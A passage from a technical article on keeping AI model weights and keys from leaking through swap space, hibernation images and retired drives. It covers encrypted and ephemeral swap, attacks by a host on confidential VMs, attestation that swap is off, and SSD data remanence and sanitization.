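| Windows 11 | Only through BitLocker, if it is on | The whole system disk | When somebody destroys it |
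| Linux with a random key | No, an administrator or installer sets it up | A swap device | When root removes the device, or at shutdown |

Windows can also clear the page file at shutdown. According to Microsoft's *Shutdown*, anyone with physical access can prevent this by unplugging the server. They would gain nothing by unplugging a machine with an ephemeral swap key, because losing power destroys the key.

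### Why a per-boot key prevents hibernation

A machine that encrypts swap with an ephemeral key can't resume from hibernation, because the key is lost when the machine powers off. At the next boot, the machine generates a new random key and reformats the swap area. It finds no image to resume from and starts normally, so any unsaved work is lost. The old image stays on the disk as ciphertext that nobody can read.

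An administrator who needs hibernation has to give the swap area a persistent key, protected by a password or a TPM. Moving daily swapping to a second area with an ephemeral key doesn't protect the old pages there, because the hibernation image contains the kernel's memory, including the ephemeral key. Anyone who can decrypt the image can use that key to decrypt those pages.

An ephemeral key prevents a machine from resuming after hibernation, but this is no loss on most AI servers because they rarely hibernate. The choice of key matters more on the laptops and workstations where developers test models.

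### What each reader gets

The four readers of a disk can recover different data under the three arrangements. The table assumes that the guest does the encryption in a confidential VM and that nobody has altered the disk.

| Reader | No encryption | Persistent key | New random key at each boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with root on the running machine | Every page not yet overwritten | Every page not yet overwritten | Pages written since the last boot and not yet overwritten |
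| Host operator | Everything the guest ever wrote | Ciphertext, readable if the key leaks | Ciphertext, with no key after the VM stops |
| Thief of the drive | Every page not yet overwritten | Ciphertext, unless the thief gets or guesses the key | Ciphertext, with no key |
| The drive's next owner | Every page not yet overwritten | The same as for a thief, with more time | Ciphertext, with no key |

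An ephemeral swap key has the largest advantage over a persistent one when the attacker is the host operator. The operator can log every encrypted page for years and wait for the key to leak, as in the "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks against encrypted models. A persistent key might leak through a stolen password, a careless backup or one of the BitLocker attacks described earlier. Once the VM stops, no copy of an ephemeral key remains to leak unless something saved the guest's memory while it was running. In an ordinary VM, neither kind of key stops the operator, who can read it from the guest's memory.

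Where the table covers theft, it assumes that the machine loses power. If a laptop is stolen while in ordinary sleep, its memory is still powered and contains the swap key. Provos pointed out in a 2001 mailing-list exchange that a system with a single key does not protect against this. OpenBSD's many keys give partial protection, because the kernel has already erased the keys for swap sections no longer in use, but the thief may recover everything else.

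Root on the running machine can read plaintext under every arrangement. The mailing-list reply on NetBSD's change gave this as a reason to doubt that protecting swap from root made sense. The objection is sound for data still in memory, but an ephemeral key can keep an intruder with root from reading older data, such as a model key that a server used before the last boot and has since replaced.

A server can run for months between boots, so an administrator may want to change the swap key more often. On Linux, a few commands turn off swap, close the encrypted device, reopen it with a new random key and turn swap back on. Turning swap off brings every page still in use back into memory, so memory must have room for them. The server from the earlier example, with 16.4 GiB in swap, couldn't do this while all its decrypted weights were in the heap, but it can once it has copied them to the GPU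 and freed the heap. Changing the swap key then would make any leftover weights and old copies of the model key in swap unreadable. A current copy of the model key in swap would return to memory, and could be swapped out again under the new key.

### When the host alters the disk

A host that controls a confidential VM's disk can also change what the guest reads back. Linux normally encrypts swap with AES-XTS, which can't detect such changes, as the CrashXTS attack on BitLocker showed. XTS is "size-preserving", as Trail of Bits put it, so a 4,096-byte page becomes 4,096 bytes of ciphertext, with no space for an authentication tag, a value computed with a key to detect changes to the data.

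Changing one bit of the ciphertext in a page of weights replaces a block of eight two-byte weights with random values. In bfloat16, about half of all random values have a magnitude of 2 or more, whereas most weights are close to zero, so even one altered block might disturb the model's answers. The same change in a page of program data would most likely cause a crash.

OpenBSD and NetBSD use AES in a different mode, cipher-block chaining (CBC), which gives the attacker more control. To decrypt a block of ciphertext c_i, the system computes

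x_i = c_(i−1) ⊕ D(c_i)

where x_i is the plaintext, D is AES decryption with the swap key, and ⊕ flips each bit of one value wherever the other has a 1. If the host flips a bit in c_(i−1), the same bit flips in x_i. The previous block turns to random data, but the attacker can make a precise change to the next one. XTS prevents such precise changes, although it doesn't detect the damage.

In a subtler attack, called replay, the host saves the ciphertext of a swap slot and returns it after the guest has written something else there. The key and the position are the same, so the old data decrypts correctly. Because the kernel reuses slots, the old page may have belonged to another program.

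A program that encrypts network messages may keep a counter in memory so that it never uses the same number twice. If the host returns an old copy of the page with the counter, the program will reuse numbers. With ciphers such as XSalsa20 or AES-GCM, anyone who intercepts two messages encrypted with the same key and number can learn how their contents differ, and often much of the contents themselves. The host can't see which page holds the counter, so the attack would require luck or good knowledge of the guest's software. The guest would also have to swap out a page it is actively using, which the host might cause by withholding memory.

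Changing the swap key prevents replay of ciphertext written before the change, because it decrypts to random data under the new key. OpenBSD automatically changes the key for each section of swap whenever that section's reference count has fallen to zero.

### What dm-integrity adds

Adding dm-integrity to dm-crypt gives each sector a tag that lets the guest detect altered data. If the tag also covers the sector's position, the guest can detect data that the host has moved from another position.

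Anjuna's *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM’s ephemeral disk* describes a commercial product that combines the two. It encrypts a VM's working disk with AES-XTS and protects it with HMAC-SHA-256 tags. The keys and the choice of algorithms are kept in the VM's private memory, so they are lost when it restarts. Anjuna uses this arrangement for a container's files, but swap could use it too.

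Each tag is 32 bytes, which adds 0.8% to a disk with 4,096-byte sectors and 6.25% to one with 512-byte sectors. By default, dm-integrity writes data to a journal first so that the data and tag still match after a crash. Swap doesn't need that protection because nobody reads it after a crash, so an administrator can turn the journal off.

The host can't create new valid disk contents, but it can return an old sector with its old tag. Anjuna's statement that no one besides the VM can modify the disk is true only in the first sense.

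To detect such a replay, the guest needs a record that the host can't replace. Intel's SGX and AMD's swap commands keep such records, and a guest could do the same for its own swap. For the 4.3 million pages in the earlier example, 32-byte tags would take about 138 MB of private memory, less than 1% of the pages' size on disk.

Linux has most of the parts for this. dm-integrity can keep its tags on a separate device, which could be a RAM disk in the guest's private memory. The host could then return an old sector, but not its old tag. Persistent storage can't use this method because its tags must survive a restart. It should work for swap in principle, but an administrator would have to test it under a real memory shortage, when the extra memory and processing it needs are scarcest.

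Even with perfect detection, the host can delete the page or withhold it. The guest then loses the data and probably crashes.

### Forged LUKS2 headers

A host may not need to attack the cipher if it can make the guest use no encryption. The LUKS2 flaw that Trail of Bits reported in October 2025 made this possible in eight confidential computing systems. The flaw matters for swap because many Linux systems keep swap in the same encrypted volume as their other files.

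A LUKS2 volume consists of a header followed by the encrypted data. The header contains one or more keyslots, each holding a copy of the volume key that a password or token can unlock. It also specifies the cipher for each keyslot and for the data. cryptsetup, the standard Linux tool for these volumes, accepted `cipher_null-ecb` for either. This "null cipher" ignores its key and returns the data unchanged.

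With a null cipher in the keyslot, any password opened the volume. A host could therefore build a complete disk without knowing the guest's keys. The guest would open the disk with its real password without seeing an error, read whatever configuration the host had put there and write its secrets in plaintext. If the guest's swap was on that volume, the host could also have read every page the guest swapped out.

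cryptsetup 2.8.1, released on 19 October 2025, rejects a null cipher in a keyslot if the password isn't empty. It still allows one for the data, because its maintainers want old volumes to keep working. They also warned that LUKS was never meant to detect changes by an attacker. So a host can copy the header of a genuine volume, leave the keyslot as it is and change only the data cipher. The guest's password unlocks the keyslot as usual, and the guest then uses the volume without encryption. The host stores the genuine volume, so it already has the header it needs.

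Confidential VMs therefore have to check the header themselves. Trail of Bits stress that the guest must first copy the header into its own memory and then open the volume with that copy. If it checked the header on the disk instead, the host could swap in another one between the check and the opening. They describe three ways to check the copy:

- The guest computes a tag over the whole header when it creates the volume, and verifies it before each use. This detects any change, and Trail of Bits recommend it where possible. Flashbots and Fortanix chose it.
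- The guest reads the settings and rejects any that it doesn't expect, for example a cipher other than AES-XTS or more than one keyslot. This also works for volumes that have no tag. Edgeless Systems, Oasis, Dstack, Cosmian and Secret Network chose it.
- The guest includes the header's settings in its attestation evidence, so that a key service can refuse to release a key to a guest with a forged header.

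The eighth project, Confidential Containers, was still developing the feature and said it would take the findings into account. *CVE-2025-58356*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw in Edgeless's Constellation 8.3 out of 10 for severity. Trail of Bits advises anyone who checks attestation evidence to reject the unpatched versions, because otherwise a host could start an old one.

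A swap area with a random key at each boot doesn't need a header. It uses dm-crypt's "plain" mode, which stores no metadata on the disk, according to cryptsetup's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The guest takes the cipher from its own configuration and makes the key in its own memory, so the host has no description of the encryption to forge. Attestation has to cover the configuration file, because a host that could alter the file could change the cipher.

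If a crypttab entry doesn't specify a mode, systemd checks whether the disk starts with a LUKS signature and, if so, opens it as a LUKS volume. A host could therefore write a forged LUKS header onto an empty swap disk before the guest starts. With cryptsetup 2.8.0 or earlier, a keyslot with a null cipher would open even with the guest's random key, and the guest would swap in plaintext. The `swap` option prevents this because it implies plain mode. A custom entry or script that sets up swap should specify plain mode explicitly.

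## Running without swap and proving it to a remote party

Encrypted swap protects a model key only if the swap key disappears in time and the host can't change the cipher. An administrator can avoid both problems by running the machine without swap. On Linux this takes `swapoff -a` and an edit to the configuration file that would otherwise turn swap back on at the next boot.

### The case for no swap

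Data that never reaches a disk needs no encryption key or erasure, and nobody has to trust the disk or its owner. Without swap, an intruder with root can't recover last month's model key from a swap area. In a confidential VM, the host has no swapped pages to log or replay, and it can't learn anything from the order in which the guest reads them back. A malicious host also gains less by withholding memory, because the guest's kernel kills a process instead of writing its pages to disk.

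Turning off swap also blocks some other routes to disk. Linux saves its hibernation image in a swap area, so a machine without one can't hibernate. Files in tmpfs stay in memory, as do GPU buffers that a driver has moved to shared memory. As with encrypted swap, the protection covers every copy of a key, and programs need no changes.

Fedora Linux has tried to eliminate disk swap from its desktops, partly because swapping can write private keys, passwords and session tokens to a persistent partition, as Down (2026) explains in *Debunking zswap and zram myths*. Encrypting swap would help, but it adds configuration and requires trusting how the system manages the key. Down, a kernel developer who has worked on swap for most of a decade, considers Fedora's choice coherent but probably not the best for memory management.

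### What happens when memory runs out

Without swap, the kernel can still drop clean file-backed pages and write dirty ones to their files. If a program decrypts a model to an ordinary file, writeback still puts it on the disk. It may do so sooner than with swap, because the kernel can't evict anonymous pages and has to take more memory from the page cache. Down lists flushing dirty pages among the kernel's first steps in a memory shortage.

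If the kernel still can't free enough memory, its out-of-memory killer ends a process. This can take a long time, because the kernel can detect that it has run out only after every other way of freeing memory has failed. Down has often seen these attempts last seconds or even minutes on simple production workloads, with programs suspended in the meantime. The kernel then often kills the largest process instead of the one with the memory leak. On a model server, the largest process is usually the server program, which then has to pass attestation and load the model again.

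When Linux kills a process because memory has run out, it makes no core dump, so the kill doesn't write the process's memory to disk. But an administrator can configure the kernel to crash instead, and a crash-dump tool may then save much of the machine's memory to a file.

### Why kernel developers defend swap

*In defence of swap* (Down, 2018) argues that swap mainly lets the kernel treat anonymous and file-backed pages alike, although many people think of it as spare memory for emergencies. If a program uses some of its memory only at startup, the kernel can swap those pages out and use the space to cache frequently read files. Without swap, the idle pages stay in memory for as long as the program runs. In a post recommending the article on the kernel community's social network, ljs described the drawback in terms of disk access, because the kernel must keep dropping cached files and may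 have to read them again.

The best evidence for this comes from Instagram, which used to run its web servers without swap. Down reports that adding disk swap with zswap, a compressed cache in front of it, reduced disk writes by up to 25%. The swapped pages compressed to about a fifth of their size. Writes probably fell because the kernel no longer had to write out dirty file pages so urgently. Down attributes the drop partly to zswap absorbing pages that would otherwise have gone to the SSD, but a machine without swap doesn't write such pages. Down warns that Instagram's workload suits zswap unusually well, because its Python processes accumulate a lot of idle memory.

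### A model server of known size

Most of these objections are weak for a machine that runs one model. The page cache on such a machine is mostly ciphertext that the server has already read and won't need again, so the kernel can drop it without harm. Swap would also free little memory. In the earlier example, the server and other programs use 8 GiB besides the weights. If half of that is idle, swapping it out frees 4 GiB, or 1.6% of the memory on a 256 GiB machine. The idle half probably includes the page with the model key, which the operator most wants to keep off the disk.

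The size of the weights is known in advance, so the operator can load the model once, measure peak memory use and buy enough memory to run without swap. The server in the earlier example has too little memory for this, unless its loader decrypts one tensor at a time. Some servers also move the intermediate results of long conversations from the GPU to main memory, and the operator has to include that space in the total.

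The objection about slow and badly chosen kills still applies if the estimate is wrong. An operator can limit the damage with a program such as systemd-oomd, which watches for memory pressure and, before the machine hangs, kills a process the administrator has chosen. The case for swap is much stronger on a developer's workstation, where the workload is unpredictable.

### Compressed swap in memory

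Linux also offers zram, a compromise between swapping to disk and running without swap. Gupta's *zram*, the kernel's documentation for it, describes a virtual disk that the kernel keeps compressed in memory. If an administrator puts the swap area there, the kernel swaps out idle pages as usual, but without writing them to disk. When a program frees a swapped page, the kernel notifies zram, which releases its copy.

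In a confidential VM, zram is part of the guest's kernel and stores its data in the guest's private memory. It uses no device outside the VM, so no page passes through a bounce buffer. The host can see no more of this data than it can of the rest of private memory, and the data is lost when the VM stops.

zram can't make room for a model that doesn't fit, though. Moving a given amount of data into it saves

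saved memory = amount × (1 − 1/compression ratio)

At Instagram's ratio of five to one, compressing all 8 GiB of the other data in the example would save 6.4 GiB. The server is 16.4 GiB short, so the remaining 10 GiB would have to come from compressing the weights. The fast compression methods that zram normally uses work by finding repeated sequences, so they would probably save very little on weights, which look partly random. zram stores incompressible pages at almost their full size.

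Zram can also make a memory shortage worse. Down describes failures at Cloudflare in March 2026, when production machines became almost unusable for 20 to 30 minutes and the kernel never killed any process. A zram disk reports its full configured size as available, even if the machine has no memory left to back it. A 377 GiB disk that is 10% full appears to have about 340 GiB free, so the kernel keeps trying to swap. Down recommends zram only for a few cases, such as keeping private data off persistent storage, and only with a program like systemd-oomd.

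### How writeback undoes the protection

zram has an optional feature, also called writeback, that moves pages from memory to a real disk. The administrator first assigns a partition to the zram disk and later tells the kernel which pages to write there. According to Gupta, the choices include pages that have been idle for a set time and pages that don't compress. The first group is likely to include the model key, and the second the weights. By default, zram decompresses each page before writing it, so the partition receives plain copies. Compressed writeback is available, but anyone can decompress the result.

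Zram writeback never starts by itself, and an administrator can't add a partition to a zram disk already in use. But root can create a second zram disk with a partition attached and swap to that one. Whoever builds the guest image can prevent this by leaving out the kernel option CONFIG_ZRAM_WRITEBACK.

Down prefers zswap for most machines, but zswap normally needs swap space on disk. It sends pages that compress badly to the disk, so a model's weights would be among the first data written there. Since Linux 6.8, an administrator can forbid swapping to disk for a chosen group of processes. Pages that zswap rejects then return to the list of active memory. If a program has many such pages, the kernel may keep trying to compress them without freeing any memory, which is a particular risk on a server full of weights. Developers are working on a version of zswap that needs no disk, which would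 compete with zram.

### Kubernetes and swap

For years, Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running containers on many machines, supported only machines without swap. Experimental swap support arrived in 2021 and became stable in 2025. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each machine, still does not start by default on a Linux machine with swap turned on, according to Kubernetes' *Swap memory management*, updated in June 2026.

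An administrator can override this, but containers still can't swap unless the administrator also chooses a mode called LimitedSwap. Kubernetes (2025) adds that swapping works only with version 2 of cgroups. In LimitedSwap mode, each eligible container gets a share of the swap area in proportion to the memory it requests:

swap limit = (memory requested / machine's memory) × swap available to containers

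A container that requests 64 GiB on a machine with 256 GiB of memory and 32 GiB of swap can swap out up to 8 GiB. An operator can exclude a model server's container from swapping by setting its memory request equal to its memory limit.

Kubernetes delivers secrets to containers as files in a tmpfs, which it mounts with the noswap option. The kubelet assumes that kernels newer than 6.3 support the option and tests older ones. If the test fails, the kubelet logs a warning and continues without it, so the kernel can write the secrets to swap. Kubernetes' *Security For Linux Nodes* recommends a kernel with noswap support on any machine that has swap. Even with noswap, the kernel can swap out the copy of the key that the server holds in memory, unless the container is barred from swapping.

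The default mode applies only to containers. Other programs on the machine can still swap, including the kubelet, which handles the secrets before they reach a container. Kubernetes strongly encourages administrators to encrypt swap, but they have to set that up themselves. It also suggests stopping system services from swapping if those services slow down, and recommends no swap on the machines that manage the cluster. Both recommendations are for performance, but they also keep secrets off the disk.

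None of these settings applies inside a confidential container. The kubelet runs on the host and controls the host's memory, but the container runs in a VM with its own kernel, which may also use swap. A customer who doesn't trust the host also can't rely on its kubelet for evidence that swap is off.

### How a swap setting goes wrong

It is easy to leave swap on by mistake, because a machine with swap on looks and behaves like any other. In *Practical, scalable alternative session encryption using one-time pads*, Abel (2012) tested a messaging system on six machines. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the messages it encrypts, and a copy left on a disk could decrypt recorded traffic. Abel had not yet added mlock, so he relied on having swap disabled. He then found that he had left swap on at one of his five rented virtual servers, the machine in Michigan. The pads were used only for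 testing and never protected anything sensitive.

Abel concluded that the program itself should guard against such mistakes and refuse to run if it can't lock enough memory. A model server could similarly read /proc/swaps, where Linux lists active swap areas, and request the model key only if the list is empty. This check would have caught the mistake in Michigan, but it would miss swap that an administrator turns on an hour later. The model's developer would also still need proof that the server makes the check.

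### What attestation can prove

Attestation identifies the software that a VM started with. It doesn't normally report whether swap is on, so the developer has to work out from the software whether the VM could ever swap. The launch measurement doesn't change while the VM runs, so if an administrator runs `swapon` after the VM passes attestation, a new report will contain the same measurement as the old one.

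The following table tests each measure against that administrator, who is assumed to have root access unless the measure prevents it.

| What the developer has verified | Does `swapon` work after attestation? | What could still defeat the measure |
|---|---|---|
| An image with no swap configured | Yes | Any writable disk |
| Hibernation disabled on the kernel's command line | Yes, it blocks only hibernation | Any writable disk |
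| No writable disk at startup | Not at first | A disk that the host attaches later |
| No remote login or shell | Nobody can run it | A flaw that lets an intruder run commands as root |
| A kernel built without swap support | No | Code loaded into the kernel, or a second kernel |

An image with no swap configured may still boot with swap enabled. systemd can recognise a swap partition on the boot disk by its type and activate it automatically, and in a confidential VM the host may be able to add such a partition. Putting `systemd.swap=no` on the kernel's command line prevents this, provided the launch measurement covers the command line. In cloud images, cloud-init configures a new VM from instructions supplied by the cloud platform, and those instructions can include creating a swap file.

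Red Hat's *Disable features that may compromise guest*, a completed work item for its confidential containers, required developers to disable ssh login and review cloud-init's features for risk. The stated purpose was to protect the guest from a malicious host in general, but disabling ssh also removes an administrator's usual way of running `swapon`.

A VM can run without a disk, entirely from memory. NVIDIA's *Early Access*, a preview of its confidential containers for GPUs, loads the guest's whole root file system from an initial RAM disk. The GPU becomes ready for use only after attestation. The host can still attach a disk to a running VM, and Confidential Containers does this to provide scratch space, so the guest also needs a policy that rejects unencrypted storage.

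A kernel built without swap support gives the clearest proof. `swapon` then fails on any disk, and hibernation can't be built in because it depends on swap. The developer needs only to compare the kernel's measurement with that of a kernel built this way. An administrator with root could still try to load a kernel module or start a second kernel, so the builder should leave out both functions or restrict them to approved code. The guest also can't use zram for swap, because that needs the same support.

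The kernel option that disables swap protects against mistakes and against an intruder who later searches the disk. Even with proof that swap is off, a malicious administrator with root access can copy the model key from memory and write it to a disk or send it over the network. To prevent this, the image must give nobody root access.

### AWS Nitro Enclaves

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves combine several of these measures. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes an enclave as a separate, restricted VM that takes processor cores and memory from a parent VM. It has no persistent storage, interactive access or external network, and it communicates only with its parent, through a local socket. Root on the parent can't read the enclave's memory. AWS's description doesn't mention swap, but an enclave has no disk to swap to and nobody can log in to run `swapon`. AWS also doesn't allow hibernation on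 a VM that has enclaves enabled.

An outside service can check this before it releases a key. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate measurements for the complete image, the kernel with its startup files, and the application. A customer can restrict a key in AWS's key service to enclaves with approved measurements. If someone starts an enclave in debug mode, its measurements are all zeros, so the key service refuses the request.

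Enclaves are better suited to a small program that handles keys than to a large model. Their published description covers processors and memory but no GPUs, so weights decrypted in an enclave would have to leave it before a GPU could use them. AWS's own hypervisor isolates the enclave and signs the evidence, so the customer has to trust AWS, which a confidential VM is meant to make unnecessary.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

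Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the servers that run AI requests in Apple's cloud. They have a disk, Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system based on iOS and macOS. A security processor called the Secure Enclave makes a new random key for the data volume at every reboot and never stores it. Anything written to the volume becomes unreadable after a restart, as with swap under a per-boot key. Apple doesn't say in this description whether the servers swap, but the same would apply to any pages swapped to that volume.

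An administrator can't run `swapon` or its equivalent on such a server. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools, and the server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it. Nobody can add to the approved list while the server is running. Apple also promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of recording it in a public log, and users' devices send requests only to servers whose measurements appear in that log. Outside researchers can therefore examine how the system handles memory. They can't do this with AWS's measurements alone, because a measurement identifies an image without revealing what it does.

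Apple designed these protections for users' requests. It says the model is protected against changes, but doesn't promise to keep the weights secret. The random key doesn't stop an intruder who takes over a running server from reading data left on the volume since the last reboot. To reduce that risk, the server deletes each request's data when the request is finished and regularly replaces the memory areas used to process requests.

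The hardware behind the service has since changed. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* confirms that some requests now run on Google Cloud and states that the same privacy commitments apply there. The 2024 design relied on the Secure Enclave in Apple's chips to discard the disk key, so servers without a Secure Enclave need another way to discard it, or no writable disk.

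## What remains on drives after a machine is retired

Pages that a server has swapped out stay on its drive even after swap is turned off, and the drive often remains in use after the server is retired. The operator may sell the drive, return it at the end of a lease or assign it to another customer, and the next user gets any data that is still readable.

Data remanence is the survival of data on a storage medium after someone deletes the data or stops using the medium. Ordinary deletion only marks the blocks as free and leaves their contents in place. On a hard disk, an administrator can usually remove old swap pages by filling the swap partition with zeros, which overwrite the pages. An SSD writes the zeros to different physical locations, so the old pages can remain on the drive.

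### Why an SSD keeps overwritten data

SSDs store data in flash memory, which can't replace data in place. Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, explain why. A drive writes to small units of flash, mostly 2 to 8 KiB in the chips they studied, and a write can only change ones to zeros. To get the ones back, the drive has to erase a whole block of 64 to 256 units. So when the kernel writes a new page to a used swap slot, the drive's controller does the following:

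1. It writes the new data to an empty unit elsewhere.
2. It updates its internal map, so that the slot's address leads to the new unit.
3. It leaves the old data where it is until it erases that block, which may be much later.

Once an SSD's controller has pointed an address to a new page, the operating system can't read the old page, but anyone who reads the flash chips directly still can. The controller also creates extra copies when it moves data still in use out of a block before erasing it. Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to an SSD, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some of them.

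SSDs have room for these copies because they contain more flash than the user can access. The drives in the 2011 tests had 6 to 25% extra. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash and 900 GB available to the user. The operating system can neither read nor overwrite the other 124 GB, which could hold seven copies of the 16.4 GiB of swapped pages from the earlier example.

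An operating system can use the TRIM command to mark blocks on an SSD as no longer needed. Windows does this with an old hibernation image, and Linux can do it for freed swap slots if an administrator turns the option on. According to Seagate's *Sanitizing Storage Devices*, the command is only a hint. The controller may or may not erase the blocks, and a data recovery laboratory may be able to read any it leaves, even if the drive returns zeros for them.

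### What laboratory tests recovered

Wei and colleagues tested the usual drive-wiping methods on 12 SSDs and USB sticks. They filled each drive with a recognisable pattern, applied one method, dismantled the drive and searched its chips for what was left of the pattern.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| The drive's built-in erase command | Worked reliably on four of the seven drives where they could check |
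| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept 1 GB of data after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file | None of 13 methods always worked, and up to 76% of a file remained on an SSD |
| Deleting files, then overwriting free space 100 times | 79 to 87% of the data remained on an SSD |
| Degaussing, which erases hard disks with a strong magnetic field | All the data remained on all seven chips tested |

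The built-in erase command failed on three drives. Two of them reported the failure accurately. The third reported success, but all its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

Wei and colleagues didn't test swap partitions, but the poor results for overwriting single files should apply to swap as well. A swap area is usually one partition or file on a larger drive, and the controller handles it like any other range of addresses.

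"Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives" describes a flash chip reader built for $1,000 and estimates that a simpler one would cost $200 and require moderate technical skill. These figures are fifteen years old, and drives have changed since. None of the 12 drives tested supported the newer command that erases every block holding user data, including blocks the user can't reach, because its specification was still a draft. Many current SSDs also encrypt everything they store, so their chips contain only ciphertext. To wipe such a drive, the controller deletes its internal key, which took less than a second on the one drive of this kind timed in the paper.

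Dismantling a drive can't confirm that it has deleted its encryption key, because the chips look the same whether or not the key still exists somewhere. Wei and colleagues had found faults in simpler commands, so they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would implement the deletion correctly. They describe an existing proposal in which the drive deletes the key and then erases every block, so that an inspector can at least check that the blocks were erased.

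The researchers also looked for a way to remove old copies as they arise. A controller can't erase a single unit of flash, but it can change every remaining 1 bit in it to 0. This caused no errors in chips that store one bit per cell. In chips that store two, it always corrupted exactly one other unit, whose data the controller would have to move first. Newer chips store three or four bits per cell, which probably makes the technique harder to use.

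### Used drives and the Morgan Stanley case

Buyers can recover data from many used drives without a chip reader, because the previous owners never wiped them. For a study, Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat of MIT bought 158 used hard drives between 2000 and 2002. They could read 129 of them, and only 12 of those had been properly wiped.

Large companies with written procedures make the same mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) sets out the commission's findings, which the company neither admitted nor denied.

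In 2016 Morgan Stanley closed two data centres, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. It hired a moving company to take away about 4,900 devices, although the company had no experience of destroying data. Many of the devices stored no data, but 53 were disk arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives in total. The contract named a specialist firm to wipe and sell the drives, with most of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley.

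Early in the project, the moving company stopped using the specialist and began selling drives to another firm without telling Morgan Stanley. That firm believed the drives were already wiped and resold them. It certified only that it had taken possession of them, but the moving company forwarded its certificates to Morgan Stanley as "certificates of destruction" and continued to charge for wiping. Nobody at Morgan Stanley read the certificates. Nobody there had checked the specialist's tracking database either, although Morgan Stanley had direct access and would have seen the entries stop.

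In October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley to say that he had bought some of the drives on an online auction site and could read the company's data. In June 2021 the company recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing. Morgan Stanley notified about 15 million customers and agreed to pay a $35 million penalty (SEC, 2022).

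A second failure in the same case is closer to swap. Morgan Stanley's branches had devices that kept fragments of recently opened documents so that they didn't have to be fetched again from a data centre. The devices could encrypt their contents, but the company didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a manufacturer's flaw meant that the devices encrypted only new or overwritten data and left older fragments readable. Staff had no reason to notice, since encryption was on and working for new data. When Morgan Stanley later checked its records, it couldn't find 42 of the devices.

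An AI company can't rely on disk arrays to protect a key. The SEC notes that arrays split data across several drives, so reading it normally requires most of them in the correct order, which would hinder someone trying to recover a whole model. But arrays usually split data into pieces of 64 KiB or more, so a 4 KiB page containing a model key would normally be complete on one drive.

Legal pressure to wipe drives is also weaker when they hold model weights. NYU Law's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* lists the rules at issue as 30(a) and 30(b) of Regulation S-P, which require financial firms to safeguard customers' records and dispose of them properly. Those rules don't cover model weights. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers has to require drive wiping in the contract and then check that it happens.

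### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual reference for wiping drives is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version came out on 26 September 2025, replacing one from 2014, and keeps the three established methods.

| Method | What the operator does | Is the drive reusable? | Old swapped page in hidden flash |
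|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every address a user can reach, or resets the device | Yes | May survive |
| Purge | Has the drive erase all its storage, or destroys the encryption key | Usually | Gone, if the drive works as specified |
| Destroy | Melts or burns the drive, for example | No | Gone |

Clearing protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal connection. Purging and destroying are meant to prevent recovery even by the best-equipped laboratory. The July draft advises against the old practice of overwriting a hard disk up to 39 times, because the extra passes add very little protection. An operator who wants more protection should purge the drive instead.

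NIST has removed most device-specific instructions from the guide and recommends following the engineering standard IEEE 2883 or another approved standard. NIST's draft still lists shredding as a way to destroy a drive, but only for the least sensitive data. According to SNIA, a storage industry association, IEEE 2883 no longer approves shredding at all, because a fragment of a disk platter 2 mm square can hold a large amount of recoverable data. At one terabit per square inch, roughly the density of current hard disks, such a fragment holds about 775 MB, or 189,000 memory pages.

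*The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), a set of slides for an industry webinar, notes that destroying drives is expensive and creates waste, and that many organisations find it less acceptable than before. More retired drives will therefore pass to new owners, and the safety of the data left on them will depend on purging.

*NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026), from Jetico, which sells wiping software, explains that under the new guide NIST no longer expects operators to read back a sample of a drive's contents after clearing or purging it, unless their own policy requires it. They can rely on the tool's completion status and look for errors. The SSD that reported success in 2011 with its file system intact would have passed that check, but reading almost any part of it would have exposed the failure.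 Reading a sample takes minutes, so it still seems worth doing on a drive that has held model keys, although it can't reveal what is in hidden flash.

Experts haven't settled how an operator should prove that a drive is clean. Chandramouli and Hibbard, who wrote the NIST guide, still list what counts as "proof" of sanitization among the open questions in their January 2026 slides.

### When destroying a key counts as erasing the data

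Cryptographic erasure makes stored data unreadable by destroying the key that encrypts it. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 30 TB drive at 2 GB per second takes more than four hours. It also makes copies in hidden flash unreadable, since they are encrypted too.

NIST accepts cryptographic erase as a way to purge a drive only under certain conditions. The table lists those conditions, drawn from the draft and from BitRaser's outline of the final text (BitRaser is another seller of wiping software). It also shows how they apply to swap encrypted with a new random key at each boot since the machine was new, and to swap that an administrator encrypted only after months of use.

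| Condition | Random key from the first boot | Encryption added after months |
|---|---|---|
| All the sensitive data was encrypted before it reached the drive | Met for the swap area | Not met |
| The encryption has a strength of at least 128 bits | Met with the usual AES settings | Met only for newer pages |
| Every copy of the key is gone | Met at power-off, unless something saved the kernel's memory | Irrelevant to the older pages, which never had a key |
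| Nobody holds a backup of the key | Met, since nobody needs one | Irrelevant to the older pages |
| The operator has a record of the erasure | Only if the operator keeps one | Only if the operator keeps one |

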